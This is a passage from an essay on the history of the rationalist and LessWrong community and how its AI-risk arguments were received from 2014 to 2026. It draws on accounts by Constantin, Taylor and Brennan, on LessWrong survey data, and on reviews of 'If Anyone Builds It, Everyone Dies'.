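In September 2016, Karnofsky published *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, and one of the three was the importance of risks from advanced AI. He explained that he had held back mainly because so few people with relevant expertise seemed worried. He had guessed that the experts had good reasons for being calm and weren't bothering to explain them. He stopped believing this as he got to know AI researchers better and saw how they received *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book on the subject. He had also come to put less weight on measurable results and quick feedback when judging ideas, though these had been among his main tests for the Institute in 2012.

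Karnofsky's opinion of the organisation improved much less. In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker he led that had grown out of GiveWell, gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute $500,000 but said it had strong reservations about the institute's research.

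## What critics and former members said later, 2014 to 2026

Karnofsky had judged the danger from AI separately from the organisation that warned about it. A year after he changed his mind, Sarah Constantin (2017), in *The Craft is Not The Community*, asked members of the community to separate their friendships from their work. Constantin was one of many people who had met through LessWrong, called themselves rationalists, and by then lived near one another in Berkeley, California.

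### A haven in Berkeley

Constantin thought the Berkeley community's core value, in practice, was "unconditional tolerance of weirdos", and she was glad of it. She lived on the same street as her friends and wanted to raise children in a place like that. Members had set up shared houses, started to organise mutual aid and made early plans for a centre for children who didn't go to school.

But she thought the community did badly at projects meant to change anything outside it. A home has to take people in, while such projects have to turn away incompetent people and expect results from the rest. "But Tesla Motors and MIT don't have to take you in," she wrote. She worked on new drugs at a company unconnected to the rationalists. She acknowledged that most people working on AI knew they needed experts, but thought they would do better without the "quirks and prejudices" of one group of friends.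 She wanted them to judge people by their track records, measure results and publish.

Karnofsky and many LessWrong members had given the Singularity Institute much the same advice in 2012. The advice is harder to dismiss as snobbery when it comes from someone who loved the community and meant to stay.

Constantin also doubted that a close community made its members more rational. She first wrote that they did no better than other educated people on a standard test of biased thinking, but corrected herself because respondents to LessWrong's 2012 survey had done significantly better on such questions than the people in the original experiments. This is a little of the evidence Karnofsky had asked for. However, many LessWrong readers had probably seen similar questions in the Sequences and may have recognised which bias was being tested.

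She was describing her neighbours in 2017, while many newcomers before 2014 knew the community only as a website. But her distinction helps explain why the early customs lasted. Bluntness, in-jokes and odd interests made LessWrong pleasant for people who fitted in nowhere else, so they had little reason to give these up to suit newcomers such as mathematicians.

A friendlier LessWrong would have lost some people too, since some early members later stayed away because the community had become too gentle for them. A commenter under the LessWrong post *The Relationship Between the Village and the Mission* recalled that the old site was for "serious STEM nerds and hard science fiction dorks". The commenter said it had since become softer and more like a fan club, which many of the old guard found abhorrent.

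### Two years at MIRI

Jessica Taylor, who had a master's degree in computer science and AI from Stanford, was the kind of recruit the Institute had always wanted. In 2015 she took a research job at MIRI, as the Institute was now known, instead of a better-paid one at Google. She described what followed in 2021 in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (the Center for Applied Rationality).

Taylor thought that making AI safe was probably much more important than anything she would do at Google, and she wanted to work with smart, ambitious people who took the Sequences seriously. She had already worked out many of the essays' ideas herself, including the use of Solomonoff induction, so she had most of the background needed to understand them. She found the work fun and did some of her best research there.

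She knew some people called MIRI a cult, since its staff held unusual beliefs and thought the future depended on a small group that included many of them. This didn't bother her when she joined, because she saw no harm in unusual beliefs if there were good reasons for them.

By her account, MIRI's leaders came to expect human-level AI much sooner in 2017 than they had before. MIRI became secretive, and researchers were not supposed to ask one another what they were working on. People discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when such AI would arrive, because discussing it might bring it closer. Someone in the community told her that if she thought it was far off, she must believe she was better at "meta-rationality" than Yudkowsky. She later added that Yudkowsky would strongly reject this way of settling a question.

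In October 2017 Taylor had a psychotic breakdown, which involved psychedelic drugs, and spent a week or two in hospital. She believed the pressure around her had contributed, but warned against blaming individuals. She also disliked the word "cult" as a diagnosis, because it made ordinary companies look healthier than they are.

This is one former employee's account, written four years later. The secrecy Taylor describes can't have put anyone off before 2014. Her choice in 2015 is more useful for understanding the earlier period, because it shows that the essays and the strange reputation didn't repel every qualified person. Vassar had thought that the people worth recruiting wouldn't mind such things, and she fits his theory. But she already agreed with much of what she read, and a researcher who didn't would have had a harder decision.

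### The promise of the Sequences

In August 2025 Ozy Brennan, in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, tried to explain why perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs had formed around the rationalist community. Some seem to have done no harm, but others traumatised their members, and Brennan linked the most notorious, the Zizians, to six violent deaths.

Brennan, a rationalist, interviewed ten people with ties to such groups and also spoke to people who remembered the community's early years. The interviewees included former partners of Brennan's. This closeness probably made people more frank, but it also gave Brennan a personal stake in the community's reputation.

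According to Brennan, the Sequences implied that the community had worked out an art of thinking better, and that anyone who learned it could join the small elite shaping humanity's future. Brennan says this is untrue. The promise appealed especially to people with serious problems, who hoped a trustworthy authority would change how they thought and give them a part in saving the world. Brennan doesn't think Yudkowsky wanted such followers. He had little to do with organising the community and kept people around him who disagreed with him.

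The promise sometimes helped people, though Sinick's acquaintances had heard delusions of grandeur in talk of this kind. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined the community and moved into Benton House, the first rationalist group house. On difficult mornings he got out of bed because he believed the entire future depended on his learning to program. He did learn, and now works as a programmer and donates to AI safety and global health.

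If Brennan is right, the tone of the early writing affected who joined as well as how many. A scientist with a secure job could dismiss the promise as a boast, while someone with no job and few friends had more reason to hope it was true. The community would then have attracted people who needed a lot of help and put off some of the people best able to help them.

Taylor told Brennan about a related danger. She said that rationalists who distrust mainstream experts decide to work things out for themselves, and some can't do it well. They then look for somebody else to trust: "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities." In 2010 Yudkowsky's attitude to experts frustrated Pigliucci for an hour. It could do much more harm to someone who had given up the usual ways of checking an idea and lived with people who all believed it.

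Brennan suggests that people should trust a line of reasoning less the longer and more abstract it is, especially if it concludes that nothing else matters. Brennan also recommends giving newcomers a realistic idea of their chances of getting a job in AI safety. In 2009 the Institute had told hesitant applicants that their timidity "destroys the world". Brennan describes people who believed something similar, couldn't find useful work and attached themselves to any group that seemed able to help.

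The interviews can't show that such groups are more common among rationalists than elsewhere, because Brennan had no comparison group. One interviewee suspected that rationalists were only "more interestingly dysfunctional". The killings happened too late to explain why anyone stayed away in 2010, but they give newcomers today a much better reason for caution than a boastful video did.

### Asking the people who drifted away

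LessWrong had high turnover even while it was growing. *2012 Survey Results* estimated that about 500 of some 1,200 respondents had also taken the previous year's survey. That survey had 1,090 respondents, so nearly 600 of them didn't take part again. Some must have been regular readers who skipped a long questionnaire. The figures don't show how many had left, or why.

In 2016 an organiser who posted as ingres extended the survey to the "diaspora", the blogs and forums to which LessWrong's users had scattered, and got 3,083 responses. *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis Part Two* reports that 84.6% of those who answered a question about commenting had not commented on LessWrong that year. Ingres asked what had been wrong with the site at its peak, whether people would consider rejoining and what they would want from a successor, but did not ask them directly why they had left.

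People could describe the site's faults in their own words, and ingres sorted their answers into categories. The most common complaint about its philosophy was narrow scholarship, with 20 mentions, followed by arrogance with 16. Ten people complained of a personality cult and ten of reinventing existing ideas. Among complaints about the community, "unwelcoming" tied for the most mentions, with 12, while ten people found LessWrong too contrarian and nine found it cultish.

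These numbers are tiny for a survey of this size, but most people skip questions that need a written answer. Cryonics gives an idea of how much the format matters. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey* reports that 252 of 1,766 respondents, or 14%, counted cryonics among their major frustrations with the site. The organiser also admitted forgetting to ask what was good about LessWrong, and warned that personal political bias might have affected the sorting.

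One reader looked for patterns in the data without running statistical tests. People who had both read and commented on LessWrong complained more overall than everyone else. A larger share of their complaints was about jargon, and a smaller share was about the focus on AI or the criticism of science. If this pattern is real, the jargon mainly annoyed people who had stayed long enough to use it, while the attitude to science mattered more to those who had never joined in. However, the survey may have missed people who disliked the jargon so much that they left early.

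Of the 1,646 people who answered the question about rejoining, 668 said they had never left. Of the 978 who had left, 557 would consider coming back, 205 would do so under certain conditions and 216 would not, so nearly four in five were open to returning. ingres read the conditions and found that the main one was having something worth reading. This suggests that many had left because they were bored or because their favourite writers had moved to other sites. The survey would have missed most people who took offence in 2010 and never looked at a related blog again.

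The answers about a successor site show what this fairly friendly group thought LessWrong had lacked.

| Feature of a successor site | More | Same | Less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing ideas against data | 78% | 21% | 1% |
| Attention to outside sources | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| Involvement of experts | 56% | 43% | 2% |
| Academic or formal style | 32% | 56% | 12% |
| Focus on AI | 13% | 56% | 31% |

Most respondents wanted LessWrong to take outsiders and evidence more seriously, but only a third wanted it to become more academic. More than twice as many respondents wanted less AI content as wanted more.

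### The short version arrives

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Lawfare, which covers law and national security, described it as an ambitious attempt to explain their outlook to a broad audience, with extensive online answers to objections. Critics had been asking for something like it since 2010.

Yudkowsky was already known for writing at length before the book came out. In *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, published in the New Statesman, Watkins (2025) joked that Soares's contribution had been to curtail Yudkowsky's "logorrhea". Clara Collier, who knew the earlier writing well, called the book more accessible and "marginally less condescending" in *More Was Possible*. But she also found it "significantly less coherent", with examples that didn't quite make sense and premises that weren't fully explained.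 Transformer's *Book Review* argued that the book ought to be a wake-up call but was, regrettably, "such a chore to read".

Some of the disappointment came from people who already took the danger seriously. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes looking forward to a clear account of how modern AI works and why experts fear it, and not finding one in the book. Any short version of the case faces the problem of inferential distance, the gap between what readers already know and what they need to know to follthe argument.

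The complaint that nobody could find the argument continued after the book came out. Two months later, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the AI safety community had "no standard argument to respond to" and no single text that unified it. Goertzel had made much the same complaint fifteen years earlier. Barnett and his co-authors work at Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they had a motive to find the case weak. When someone reposted their essay on an effective altruism forum, a commenter answered that Yudkowsky had anticipated their demand for empirical evidence "in the sequences, unsurprisingly".

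The religious comparison also returned. Watkins called Yudkowsky a guru and accused him of confusing an old human obsession with death and a modern fear of a "techno-deity". Shariatmadari (2025), in the Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, brought up the old prediction about nanotechnology and 2010. But he added that someone can be "overconfident, inconsistent, a serial doom-monger, and still be right", and that readers have every incentive to disbelieve such a book. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* went further and argued that all that matters is whether the central claim is true.

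That is the right question for someone who has time to study the claim, but someone deciding whether to spend a weekend on the book may reasonably consider the author's record first. Garfinkel, who had drawn attention to the failed predictions in 2022, later conceded that he had not properly supported his view of how far people should defer to Yudkowsky. He still thought the record showed a bias towards dramatic, overconfident predictions. Another contributor replied that anyone doing pioneering work will have a mixed record, and that more cautious researchers look better only because they never made large claims.

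The Spectator's *The end is nigh* was harsher and called the book partly "third-rate sci-fi". The reviewer complained that the authors often admitted they were outside their expertise but still made "huge, confident recommendations". One was that nuclear powers should threaten military strikes on any country that pursued such research. The reviewer thought this could start a nuclear war, so a gentler style would not have made the proposal acceptable.

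### Blunt or moderate

The community still disagreed about tone. The *Book Review* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's later blog, describes two camps. One wants to introduce the subject cautiously so that academics, companies and governments will keep listening. The other, MIRI, believes that the public is tired of carefully tested messages and might act if someone stated the danger clearly. Both camps say what they believe, and each also thinks its message is better public relations.

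Sinick and Nesov had argued about this in 2010. The question is partly factual, and each camp may be right about a different audience. Someone could test this by giving similar groups of readers either a blunt or a moderate version of the same argument, then comparing how many finished it, believed it and still took it seriously a month later. Voters might respond differently from machine learning researchers. Book reviews are a poor substitute for such a test because reviewers have to keep reading when ordinary readers would stop.

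The reviews show that embarrassment was still an obstacle. Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* recommended the book to people who had heard the argument only from those who scoffed at it. Asterisk's *Rat Traps* reports that in liberal circles, admitting to reading the rationalists can still feel like a "social misstep". The same essay considers the charge that rationalists merely rediscovered what academics already knew, and concludes that the best of them were "highly serviceable retailers of knowledge". Most academics had judged them more harshly around 2010.

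### Hearing it from someone else

One effective altruist has described how she overcame her resistance. She read a lot of LessWrong in the summer of 2011 and could see that a badly designed AI might end everything. But she was committed to global health and didn't want another cause competing for the money. Donating to the Institute seemed to be the only thing she could do about AI, and she didn't understand how its work would help. The people also seemed to be "California tech guys", and that wasn't her culture.

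In 2017 a colleague of the effective altruist became very worried about how soon powerful AI might arrive. The colleague was a former civil rights lawyer from Detroit, whom the effective altruist considered one of her own people. The effective altruist began to take the danger seriously, and by then she could also find projects she understood, such as work on AI policy. The colleague had once worked at an early version of MIRI, so the warning came from much the same source as before.

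Her story supports Sinick's later view that his own bad impression came partly from a clash of cultures, but her reasons are hard to separate. She changed her mind after meeting a messenger she trusted, but by then the field had grown and she had become a mother, which made the future feel more important to her. She reconstructed this account years later and said she had not spelled out her early reasons to herself at the time.

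Other people changed their minds mainly because AI improved. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *The AI people have been right a lot* had considered AI "a nothingburger" and thought it ludicrous to expect human-level machines by 2047. The commenter now believes that the safety community was right about the pace of progress, and perhaps even too pessimistic, but saw it as a separate question whether the community has done much to reduce the danger.

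Goodwill and technical knowledge were not always enough for a newcomer to form a view on AI risk. In *How I failed to form views on AI safety*, a data scientist who helped run an effective altruism group in Finland describes reading the arguments specifically to form an opinion and ending up without a coherent one. She had met few people who worked on the problem, so she relied mostly on texts, as newcomers to LessWrong did in 2009.

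Newcomers can now hear the warning from many more people. In 2023 prominent AI researchers and other public figures signed a statement that AI posed a risk of human extinction. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Some of the signatories may have first become concerned by reading the Sequences. But Kruel asked in 2010 whether he was expected to "just believe Eliezer Yudkowsky", and someone with his doubts today could ask an engineer at one of these companies instead.
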